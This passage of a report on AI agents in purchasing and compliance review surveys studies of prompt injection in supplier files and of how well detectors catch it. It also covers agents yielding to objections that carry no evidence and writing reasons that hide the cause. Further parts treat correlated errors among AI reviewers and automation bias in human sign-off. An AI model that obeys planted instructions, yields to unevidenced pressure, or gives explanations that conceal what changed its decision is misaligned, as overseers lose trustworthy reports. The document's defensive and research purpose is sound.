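Converting each file to plain text before the model reads it, as is often suggested, can backfire by removing the formatting that would reveal hidden text. Keuper tried five ways of reading a PDF that contained hidden text. Three of them, including ChatGPT's web service, passed the hidden text on as if it were ordinary text. The other two, Google's Gemini service and a tool that read an image of the page, ignored it. The conversion therefore needs to keep only what a person would see.

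Software can also compare the visible page with the extracted text and report any difference. Zhang and colleagues built two versions of this check. The faster one took 1.35 seconds and cost about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, and roughly 86% of the résumés it flagged contained deliberately hidden content. The slower one took 25 seconds, cost 1.3 cents and was right about 93% of the time. Many of the false alarms came from decorative text and leftovers from document templates, so a flag justifies inspecting the file but not refusing the supplier. Bicakci proposes keeping fingerprints of the original and cleaned files, and a report of anything suspicious, so that an applicant can contest what the software did.

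None of this stops an instruction printed openly in a contract. Companies sell detectors for this purpose, which are small models that flag injected instructions. Heimann and colleagues, who work for the contract-review company Ivo, ran 11 of them on 683 commercial contracts and 510 public ones, all with no added attacks. Four detectors flagged more than 60% of the commercial contracts, and two of those four flagged every public contract. The others raised fewer false alarms but missed most of the instructions the researchers then planted. When tuned to a false-alarm rate of 1%, no detector found more than 38% of the planted instructions. These are probably hard to pick out because contracts are full of commands to the parties.

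General-purpose models did far better. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to look for text meant to manipulate an automated reader, raised no false alarms on the clean contracts. When Claude Haiku 4.5 screened the contracts and Opus checked whatever Haiku flagged, the two models found 90% of the planted instructions, again without false alarms, for less than a sixth of the cost. A supplier who could test its wording in advance might evade detection more often. The researchers didn't test hidden text or plain false statements.

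Recording an attempt to influence the reviewer is useful too, but the record can repeat confidential information. In one of Watson's trials, Claude reported that a quote contained an instruction to change the price, and it used the real price of $11,040. In another, it noticed a confidential reference number that didn't belong in the document, but copied the number into its warning.

Detectors don't help when the document contains a false claim and no instruction. The buyer has to check the claim against a source that the supplier doesn't control. For the payroll supplier's security certificate, this means confirming it with the body that issued it, using contact details from outside the file. An online directory may be no better than the questionnaire if suppliers write their own entries. *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes an industrial purchasing system that treats a supplier's claim as unknown,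 and keeps the product off the list of valid options, until authoritative evidence supports the claim. This rule is sensible, but it's an untested design choice. Checking claims also takes time, so a company would probably apply the rule only to facts that can change the decision.

The remaining defence is to limit what a manipulated model can do. Financiarul's *Un fișier-capcană poate determina agenții AI să divulge datele firmei* points out that a hostile document can only misuse permissions the company has already granted. An agent that compares offers might leak a competitor's prices if it can also search the contract archive and send email. Restricting the agent to reading the offers limits any leak to their contents.

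*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested keeping an applicant's text in a separate channel from the instructions. On synthetic résumés, this separation alone stopped every attack from changing the outcome, while a full set of filters without it let 16.7% of attacks succeed. This is a single test by an independent researcher, and real attackers may find methods it didn't include.

For the payroll purchase, a model could read the supplier's documents and fill in a fixed form, and a rule engine could then apply the policy, as in PolicyGuard. An instruction in the documents to approve the purchase would have no effect, because the model cannot set the status to "approved" and the form has no field for it. But if the documents lead the model to enter "yes" under "agreement signed", the rule engine will approve the purchase. That answer should therefore come from the company's own contract archive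 or from the person who countersigned the agreement.

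## Pressure on the agent, and errors that several agents share

Pressure on a reviewer can also come from inside the organisation. Suppose the agent suspends the payroll purchase because nobody has signed the data-processing agreement. The head of HR, who wants the new system running by January, replies that this is too strict. The agent should change its decision if she attaches the signed agreement, but it should keep the purchase suspended if she only repeats that she disagrees, because it has learned nothing new about the supplier.

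Organisations often have a person or a second agent check an AI agent's work. This check is much less useful if the agent gives way to anyone who objects, or if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

### Objections without evidence

Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested how language models respond when someone disagrees with them but offers no evidence. Each model played a senior associate at an audit firm checking a fictional manufacturer's accounts. It had to estimate how much the manufacturer should set aside for unpaid customer bills, unsaleable stock or warranty claims. In every case the company had set aside less than the auditors expected, which makes its profit look higher. There were six cases, one with a large shortfall and one with a small shortfall for each of the three accounts.

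In every trial the model saw management's explanation for the low figure, and in half of them it also saw three supporting documents, including a signed agreement. After giving its estimate, the model received a message saying that someone had reviewed the estimate, considered it too high or too low, and had no further information. This person was the engagement partner (the senior auditor in charge), a colleague of equal rank, an auditor from another firm conducting an outside review, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). As a control, the model received a neutral request to confirm or revise its answer.

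Wang tested 12 settings, each one model at one level of reasoning. The models came from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, Anthropic's Claude family and two open families, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Each setting made 36 first estimates and then received every follow-up message on each estimate. This produced 9,050 usable second answers, including the controls.

Case ar01 shows how Wang measured movement. The manufacturer has set aside $850,000 for unpaid bills, and the audit team expects between $1.9 million and $2 million. An estimate of $850,000 counts as 0, and an estimate of $1.95 million, the midpoint of the team's range, counts as 100. Suppose a model reads the supporting documents and estimates $1.4 million, which is 50. The partner calls this too low without giving a reason, and the model raises it to $1.73 million, which is 80. The objection alone has moved the estimate by 30 points,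 or $330,000.

The table gives the average change in the estimate, in points, for seven of the settings. A minus sign means the estimate moved towards the company's own figure, and the percentage is the share of trials in which the estimate moved at all.

| Setting | Partner: "too high" | Partner: "too low" | CFO: "too high" | CFO: "too low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 (0%) | +8 (8%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
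| GPT-6 Sol, high reasoning | −1 (3%) | +19 (44%) | 0 (0%) | +4 (6%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | −7 (17%) | +16 (94%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (3%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 (11%) | +10 (44%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 (75%) | +30 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 (94%) | +30 (100%) | −12 (42%) | +4 (33%) |
| Gemma 4 with reasoning | −59 (100%) | +77 (100%) | +3 (8%) | +71 (100%) |

The partner's objection shifted the average estimate significantly more than the neutral message did in nine of the 12 settings. The colleague's and the outside auditor's objections each did so in seven. Under a stricter test that corrects for the number of settings, the counts fall to eight for the partner, three for the colleague and six for the auditor, so the evidence about colleagues is the weakest.

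The CFO had much less influence. When he called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 settings, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet never lowered it, though a lower estimate would have suited the company. Claude Haiku lowered it in about a third of trials and the two Qwen settings in about a quarter.

The outside auditor influenced the models about as much as the colleague did, so the models seem to have distinguished people by whether they had a stake in the result, rather than whether they worked inside the company. The experiment didn't include a colleague with a stake, like the head of HR in the payroll example, although in most companies the people who object to a suspension are the ones who want the purchase.

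The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus moved almost only towards the more cautious, higher estimate. Sonnet, Haiku, Gemma and Qwen with reasoning moved in both directions. Neither a model's size nor its level of reasoning explained the difference.

Yielding only towards caution is safer, but it has drawbacks. In all but one of the settings, the first estimates fell significantly once the models had the supporting documents, so the models did respond to evidence. When the cautious models then yielded to an objection, they usually returned to about the figure the audit team had originally expected. The objection therefore seems to have undone part of the effect of real evidence. An agent that did this in the payroll review might ask the supplier to resend documents because a colleague had complained.

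The models' written reasons would make the partner's influence hard to notice. Models that changed their estimates usually worked out the new figure from the case materials, and only a minority of their explanations mentioned the objection. A reader of the final report would see a reasoned estimate and might count the partner's agreement as a second opinion, even though the partner's objection had caused the change. Wang recommends keeping the whole exchange, including every objection.

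### Career hints and human auditors

In some trials the partner also mentioned that promotions were coming up and that the model was the front runner, or the CFO mentioned that the company would be hiring and had been impressed with the model's work. In every setting, the models yielded less when the message included one of these hints than when it included an irrelevant remark of similar length, and the difference was significant in seven settings. The share of answers that escalated the matter also rose by 41 percentage points, and the share that named a threat to independence rose by 59 points.

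Part of the reduction may come from the praise in the hints. An early version of the irrelevant remark said the working papers were in good order, and made the models yield less even though it offered them nothing. The models also treated the two hints differently. Claude Opus identified the CFO's job hint as a threat in every trial, but never the partner's promotion hint. The profession's code of ethics makes a similar distinction, but a promotion can influence an auditor too.

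Human auditors behaved differently in the older studies that Wang cites. In a 2001 experiment by Lord and DeZoort, auditors were more willing to approve a seriously misstated balance when a superior told them to, but peer pressure had no significant effect. Other studies found that client pressure led auditors to propose smaller corrections, although excessive pressure led some to propose larger ones. Findings on career incentives are mixed, and one study found that career concerns made auditors more cautious about important clients.

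Wang did not test human auditors, so the contrast between them and the models comes from separate experiments. The peer pressure also differed, because the human auditors in the earlier work sensed what their peers expected, while the models received an explicit request.

The cases have no correct answer, so the experiment measures only whether the models changed their estimates, and a change may have been an improvement. The models had no tools, so they couldn't look anything up. Each person also objected only once and gave no argument, whereas a real head of HR might object three times and give a bad reason each time.

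Wang suggests instructing the agent to treat any objection without evidence as a request for evidence, but hasn't tested this. Making the agent more resistant to objections could also make it more likely to reject valid ones. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, studied 23 open models and found that measures that helped them resist wrong answers from other models generally also made them less likely to accept right ones.

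### Requests for exceptions and assurances from interested people

A person who wants something from an agent can also argue for an exception. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) built a test from 20 airline customer-service tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Wang cites the paper as an example of self-interested users talking an agent into forbidden exceptions. The same could happen in a review if the people who want a purchase can discuss it with the agent.

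Someone can also mislead an agent with an optimistic assurance. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) used transcripts of 100 sales calls and asked models whether each potential customer was worth pursuing. In one call, the sales representative says the order fits the customer's budget and installation takes a day, but the company's records show that the order is $1,400 over budget and installation takes three days.

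In 31 cases the representative's assurance contradicted the records. A model that read only the transcript accepted the deal in 29 of them, and across seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, the share was between 87% and 97%. The models didn't have the price list or the installation policy, so they couldn't have known that the assurances were false. Only three of the failing deals came without any assurance, which is too few to show whether the models would have done better if the representative had said nothing. Balakavi, who works for AmpUp, describes the result as persuasion but accepts that the test doesn't prove the assurances caused the errors.

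Giving the models the records didn't solve the problem. With the price list and policy, GPT-4o mini found more of the real problems but also rejected many good deals, and its share of fully correct answers fell from 41% to 18%. When the model only extracted the facts and ordinary software checked them against the records, the share rose to 85%. The gap was much smaller for a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 76% when it did the checks itself and 80% when software did them.

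If the head of HR writes during the payroll review that the supplier "has signed everything", the agent should check this against the contract archive, just as it would if the supplier had made the claim.

### Why a second check catches less than expected

Suppose an agent reviews 1,000 purchases that the policy requires the company to stop, and wrongly approves 8% of them, or 80. The company adds a second agent with the same error rate and lets a purchase proceed only if both agents approve it. If the second agent's errors were independent of the first agent's, it would approve 8% of those 80 purchases, or about six, and catch the other 74.

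But the second agent may have trouble with the same files. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 questions in which a model picks the better of two answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. At that rate, the second agent would approve 51 of the 80 bad purchases.

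The share of cases both agents get wrong equals the first agent's error rate multiplied by the chance that the second is wrong when the first is. If their errors were independent, that would be 8% of 8%, or 0.64% of all cases. With the measured overlap, it is 64% of 8%, or about 5.1%. The second agent still removes more than a third of the false approvals, but a company that assumed independence would expect it to remove more than nine tenths. Adding it also causes more wrongful refusals, because either agent can now stop a good purchase.

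Picking the better of two answers is a different task from reviewing a supplier's file, so the overlap there could be higher or lower than 64%. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the reference answers, because several accurate models would then all appear to be wrong on the same question. Difficulty explains another part. When Hossain and his co-authors allowed for how hard each question was for the strongest models, the average correlation between those models' errors fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. (A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the models always err together.)

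### How much different models have in common

Buying the second agent from another company may not help much. In the same test, the errors of strong models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a strong model and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. A majority vote of six strong and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved by themselves.

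Statisticians express the loss as a number of effective votes. For *n* reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, this number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*). The errors of GPT, Claude and Grok had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three are equivalent to 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent reviewers.

Larger panels show the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how short texts relate to each other, for example whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. On one set of questions, the panel's unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, whereas those of independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Human annotators also shared errors, but less often, and were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

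Kohli found that the best single model roughly matched or beat the whole panel. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product data for online shops. Its panel beat every individual judge, although the 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the family did help there. The evidence on switching suppliers is therefore mixed, and the benefit probably depends on the task.

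Agents may share more errors as their models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models.

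Shared errors also affect the people being reviewed. Kim and his co-authors simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, almost every applicant would have gotten at least one interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none. Likewise, a supplier whose documents confuse one buyer's model may have trouble with other buyers, even if those buyers use different products.

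A second review by a different model can still find more errors than a second review by the same model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by that model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, this wasn't significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original model.

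Song, who works alone, left out one set of earlier results because he couldn't confirm where its text came from. The remaining records for the original model are also unverified. Even if the figures are right, the best pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

### Agents that see each other's answers

Two reviewers can also become less independent by reading each other's conclusions. Hussain and Nielbo had each model answer a question, then told it that several other models had all given a different answer. When the others were wrong, the model gave up its own correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and on 71.0% of questions that required recalling a fact. It usually switched to the group's answer.

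*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites work by Qu and others in which models were easier to mislead than to correct, so right answers may spread less easily than wrong ones. Who gives the answer can matter too. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models followed wrong answers more when they came from the model's own group, and less when they came from an outside group. Wang's outside auditor was at least as persuasive as a colleague, so group membership may matter less when the outsider has a professional role.

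The second agent should therefore read the file and record its own decision before it sees the first agent's. Song reports that in his earlier pilot, agents in a chain could see the previous stage's conclusions, and the later agents only confirmed them. The pilot is weak evidence, but it fits the other results. Wang raises a similar concern about audit firms, where two agents that review each other might agree out of deference, and the record would look like ordinary agreement.

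At some gates, such as Canale's general gate, the agent does need the earlier conclusions and the conditions attached to them. There the organisation could have the agent examine the file before reading the earlier opinions, so that the record shows whether those opinions changed its assessment.

### One model at several gates

Companies have long divided sensitive work so that no single employee controls all of it. For example, the person who adds a supplier to the payment system is not allowed to approve that supplier's invoices. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces this practice, called separation of duties, to accounting, and quotes a warning that it may become self-approval if agents can approve one another's requests.

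Separate accounts and permissions limit what each agent can do, but they don't make the agents' judgments independent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists shared blind spots as a risk whenever several stages use the same underlying model, similar training or the same instructions.

Suppose the legal, security and compliance gates for the payroll purchase all use the same model, and it mistakes the supplier's "Data Protection Statement" for a signed data-processing agreement. The legal agent approves the purchase, the security agent assumes that the supplier has accepted binding duties to protect the data, and the compliance agent records the agreement as in place. The general gate then receives three approvals that look independent but rest on the same misreading.

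Gates may share fewer errors than the judges in the studies above, which all answered the same question. A security reviewer checks different things from a lawyer, so many of their errors will be unrelated. Nobody seems to have measured this for specialist gates. Luna's failures in Canale's benchmark did tend to occur in the same projects, but mistakes carried over from one gate to the next could also explain that.

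A company can reduce the risk by having the gates get important facts from different sources. If the legal agent reads the contract and the compliance gate checks the signed copy in the archive, one misreading can no longer get through both. The company can measure how much the second agent adds by giving both agents files with known defects and counting how many of the first agent's misses the second one catches.

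## The human work that remains: checks, exceptions and upkeep

When a company adds a person instead of a second agent, it usually expects that person to catch the agent's mistakes. In the payroll purchase, the agent might recommend approval and note that a signed data-processing agreement is on file. The legal reviewer sees the recommendation, the reason and a button that says "confirm". If she clicks it without opening the agreement, her confirmation adds no check on the agent's recommendation. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Checking carefully enough to catch errors takes time, which reduces the savings from the agent.

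### Whether the person catches the errors

One of the tests most similar to a compliance review comes from debt lawsuits. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over a debt respond. When someone doesn't respond, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check whether its papers meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for this check using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each of seven requirements, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and shows passages that software has matched to the original file.

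The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to review real case files with or without the assistant, with up to ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate in judging the requirements and took about a quarter less time.

| Requirement | Student alone | Assistant alone | Student with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
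| Last payment date, and claim within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Sum requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

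The students clearly did better with the assistant. For a company deciding whether it still needs the person, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. Adding a student raised the assistant's accuracy by one to three points on six requirements and lowered it by two points on the seventh. The study doesn't show that these differences are more than chance.

Averages can also hide the errors that matter most. In 18 of each group's reviews, the company had asked for more than its complaint allowed. Students working alone caught 61% of these cases, and students with the assistant caught 94%. In six reviews, the record of who had owned the debt was defective, and both groups missed half of them. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some on points that students working alone had judged correctly.

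In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers a 45-question test on the rules of SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. The caseworkers work for non-profit organisations that help people apply for SNAP. A control group answered alone and got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared these suggestions in advance and varied their accuracy from 53% to 100%.

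With the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, caseworkers scored 76%. This was 27 points higher than when working alone, but about 20 points lower than if they had copied every suggestion. On hard questions they scored only 65% even when every suggestion was correct. They also followed bad advice, and on the questions that the control group found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds.

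The researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, and 37% of the caseworkers failed an attention check. Careful reviewers who can consult the file might do better, although the results were similar when the inattentive participants were excluded.

A human reviewer can add more errors to an agent's decisions than they correct. Suppose an agent is wrong in 40 of 1,000 cases. The reviewer corrects 24 of those errors but also overrules 3% of the 960 correct decisions, which adds about 29 new errors and raises the total from 40 to 45. The reviewer may still be worth having if the 24 corrected errors were false approvals and the 29 new ones are unnecessary requests for a document.

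Other studies have found that people often reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) put the rate of automation bias among pathologists at about 7%. The pathologists were reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestion was right.

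Automation bias also seems to depend on who is checking. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. This suggests specialist reviewers may be less prone to it, but an expert in an experiment may be more attentive than one confirming their two-hundredth supplier of the week. Research on how people oversee AI in real workplaces is only beginning, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

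### What helps the person notice

Explanations from the agent don't necessarily help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations could make people rely too much on an AI, but reduced this over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than working it out. Worledge's results fit this pattern. The students gained most on requirements that involved searching many pages for a date, a balance or an address, which a quotation from the file makes easy to check.

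Small amounts of extra work can also discourage reviewers from correcting an AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse-gas reports. When participants had to type in the right value after flagging an error, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. An approval screen has the same flaw if reviewers can approve the agent's decision with one click but must explain a rejection in writing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, which would remove the difference in effort.

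People who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors in the emissions figures, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. A bonus payment made no meaningful difference. Warnings may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's biases. A company that uses warnings would have to check that its reviewers don't also start rejecting correct decisions.

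The reviewer can also record a decision before seeing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* notes that research on people supports this. However, the reviewer then has to do the whole review, so the company saves little or no time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) adds that mandatory checks can become a formality, or make people hold more firmly to a mistaken first view. Deciding first therefore probably makes more sense for a sample of cases or the most serious ones than for every case.

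### How many seconds a reviewer has

The Los Angeles court receives as many as 30,000 debt requests a year that need manual review. Worledge and colleagues estimate that its research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each. In that time, the attorney has to check a file of about 55 pages against more than a dozen requirements, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each.

If the volume rises tenfold and the number of staff stays the same, those 240 seconds per case fall to 24, or less than two seconds per requirement. Debt buyers could cause part of such a rise by using AI to file more cases. A company could cause a similar rise by having its agent review all the small suppliers nobody used to check, while the same two lawyers confirm the results.

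The assistant's measured time savings are far too small to make up for this. People who need 26% less time per case can handle about 35% more cases, but handling ten times as many would require 90% less time per case. In 24 seconds, a reviewer can read the agent's recommendation but can't do much to check it against a long contract.

It is less clear how much worse people get at catching errors when they hurry. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent among the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions*, though it may have made the bias more severe. The study recorded few cases of the bias, so it could easily have missed an effect on frequency.

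*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes human approval of every decision as the strongest form of control, but says it degrades into rubber-stamping when reviewers have too many cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that people can't approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends requiring a person to decide at certain points, based on how risky and reversible the action is, and using methods such as batch review elsewhere.

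### Fewer checks, better aimed

A hurried approver should be compared with real reviewers, who also make mistakes. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted judgment after manual review. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had defects that should have led to a smaller award, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first. In a sample of 92 requests, six had defects of the most serious kind, and the court had refused none of them. The document-review studies also found that competent reviewers often disagree about the same file.

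Checking fewer cases more carefully may catch more errors. Suppose an agent approves 1,000 purchases a month, ten of them wrongly, and a reviewer has 20 hours to check them. The reviewer can spend 72 seconds on every purchase or 15 minutes on each of 80.

If the reviewer picks the 80 purchases at random, they will contain 0.8 false approvals on average, so a quick look at all 1,000 would do better if it caught just one of the ten. But if the company can choose 80 purchases that contain half of the false approvals, and the longer review catches them all, the quick look has to catch more than five to do better. Random checks are mainly useful for estimating how often the agent is wrong, so the company needs some idea of where to look if it wants to catch individual errors.

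State agencies calculate SNAP benefits, and from October 2027 a state will have to pay part of the benefits itself if its payment errors amount to 6% or more of the total. An agency can have an experienced employee re-check a case before paying, but it lacks the staff to re-check every case. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) used federal audit records, which show where the errors were, to simulate and compare three methods of choosing which cases to re-check.

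In the first method, a statistical risk model picks the cases most likely to contain an error, and employees have to find it. In the second, an AI flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In the combined method, employees check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the unflagged cases. Of 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below that level, the risk model brought 25 and AI flags alone brought 19. Where both the risk model and the combined method succeeded, the risk model cost about seven times as much at the median.

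Much of this advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of the flags point to a real error, that an employee spends five minutes on each flag, and that the employee corrects 80% of the real errors flagged. At those rates, an hour of checking flags would correct nearly eight errors. An ordinary check takes ten minutes for each part of a case and succeeds half the time, so an hour of ordinary checks would correct at most three parts, even if every part contained an error. The combined method remained cheaper in most jurisdictions under every alternative assumption in the study, but the study did not have an AI read any real case files.

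An AI also can't flag a problem that leaves no trace in the documents, such as a job the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, the errors the AI flagged were not enough on their own to bring the state's error rate below 6%.

In one state, experienced caseworkers needed less than five minutes per case to check only income, and about seven and a half minutes for a broader check. The state projected that targeted checks would reduce its error rate by about a quarter.

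Targeted checks only cover places where somebody expects trouble, so a company also needs random ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the cases where the person agreed with the agent. If the payroll reviewer confirmed 50 approvals and a careful second reviewer finds that four lacked a signed agreement, the company knows that her confirmations aren't reliable.

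### Skills and unwritten knowledge

Automation can leave people with the difficult work of monitoring and intervening, a concern that Canale traces to Bainbridge's work in 1983. A lawyer who receives only exceptions no longer sees hundreds of ordinary supplier contracts a year. She may gradually lose her sense of what an ordinary contract looks like, which she needs to recognise a strange one. Junior reviewers may never acquire that sense, because the agent now handles the simple cases that juniors used to learn on.

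*Trusting the Tool* mentions research on office work in which people with fluent AI help felt they understood a lot but learned the least. That research is about learning something new, so it applies more to the juniors than to the experienced lawyer. The sign-off experiments were too short to show whether reviewers lose skill. Worledge's students, for example, took part for four hours.

Reviewers also know things that nobody has written down. One may know that a certain supplier always sends last year's certificate first, or that the head of purchasing agreed to an informal limit after a bad contract. Canale lists such unwritten knowledge among the conditions that can make automation fail. Before reassigning its reviewers, a company could ask them to explain their decisions on old files, but they may not think to mention what seems obvious to them.

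Someone also has to notice when a rule should change. Several judges in Los Angeles, for example, are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay evidence. Worledge and colleagues cite the legal scholar Crootof's warning that software can slow such changes when it is costly to alter, and they consider this an unsolved problem in their own system.

If reviewers decided some ordinary cases without the agent every week, they would stay in practice, and the company could compare their decisions with the agent's. Maintaining the system requires different skills. In experiments described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), highly experienced auditors largely ranked analytical thinking among their strongest skills, and advanced data analytics and IT among their weakest. A company may therefore be unable to assign maintenance to the reviewers whose time the agent has freed.

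### Adding up the hours

Canale's labour account includes every human hour needed to deliver the same reviews at the same quality, whether project teams, suppliers or the review department do the work. If the head of HR now has to fill in a long form with facts that the legal reviewer used to find in the contract, the company has moved the work to her without eliminating it.

The account compares the hours after automation with the hours before:

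ρ = [φη + (1 − φ)μ + r + b_A] / (1 + b_H)

If ρ is 0.6, people work 60% of the hours they used to. If it is above 1, automation has added work. The last column gives the values for an invented team.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| φ | Share of the old case-handling hours that went into cases that are now exceptions | 0.40 |
| η | Time an exception takes now, divided by the time those cases used to take | 1.5 |
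| μ | Time people still spend on an ordinary case, divided by the time it used to take | 0.22 |
| r | Extra correction and rework per case, divided by the old average time per case | 0.05 |
| b_A | Regular upkeep after automation, divided by the old case-handling hours | 0.15 |
| b_H | Regular upkeep before automation, divided by the old case-handling hours | 0.05 |
| ρ | Total human hours after automation, divided by total hours before | 0.89 |

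Because of the first two terms, the share of cases that an agent handles is a poor guide to the work it saves. Say the team handled 100 cases at an average of one hour each, and the agent now passes 20 of them to people. In Canale's example, exceptions used to take twice as long as the average case, so those 20 took 40 of the 100 hours. If each exception now takes 50% more effort, perhaps because the specialist first has to work out what the agent did, the 20 exceptions take 60 hours. The team therefore saves at most 40% of its case-handling time, even though the agent handles 80% of the cases.

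Canale gives the general relationship as φ = q + Cov(T, e(T)) / h₀. Here *q* is the share of cases that become exceptions, *T* is the time a case used to take, *e(T)* is the chance that a case of that length becomes an exception, and h₀ is the average of *T*. The covariance is positive when longer cases are more likely to become exceptions. In the example, *q* is 20% and the covariance term adds 20 percentage points, so φ is 40%.

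The other 80 cases used to take 45 minutes each. Suppose a person now spends ten minutes confirming each one, which adds about 13 hours. Corrections add five hours, and upkeep rises from five hours to 15. The total falls from 105 hours to about 93, a saving of 11%. A more thorough check, at 20 minutes per ordinary case, would raise the total to about 107 hours, more than the team worked originally.

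Measuring only the hours of human work can make a bad agent look good, because a false approval adds rework only if someone discovers it. Canale therefore insists on comparing the hours at the same quality.

### Four scenarios and a small route

Canale applies the account to an invented organisation with 140 full-time posts in nine areas of review. Exceptions make up 16% to 33% of cases in each area and used to take up 46.86% of all hours. The same cases become exceptions in all four scenarios. The table breaks down the posts each scenario requires, calculated from his inputs.

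| Assumptions | Exceptions | Ordinary checks | Rework | Upkeep | Total posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions take half as long as before; no rework or upkeep | 32.80 | 10.72 | 0 | 0 | 43.52 |
| Exceptions take as long as before; 120 hours of upkeep per area each month | 65.60 | 10.72 | 0 | 9 | 85.32 |
| The same, plus half an hour of rework per case | 65.60 | 10.72 | 3.75 | 9 | 89.07 |
| Exceptions take 50% longer; longer ordinary checks; two hours of rework per case; 240 hours of upkeep | 98.40 | 37.52 | 15 | 18 | 168.92 |

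In the first scenario the organisation needs fewer than a third of its original posts. In the last it needs 29 more than it started with, although about three quarters of cases still follow the automated path. Exceptions account for most of the posts in every scenario, so a company would gain more from making them easier to resolve than from speeding up the ordinary checks. None of the scenarios reaches Canale's target of an 80% reduction. Even with no checks, rework or upkeep, people would have to resolve exceptions in less than 43% of the old time to reach it.

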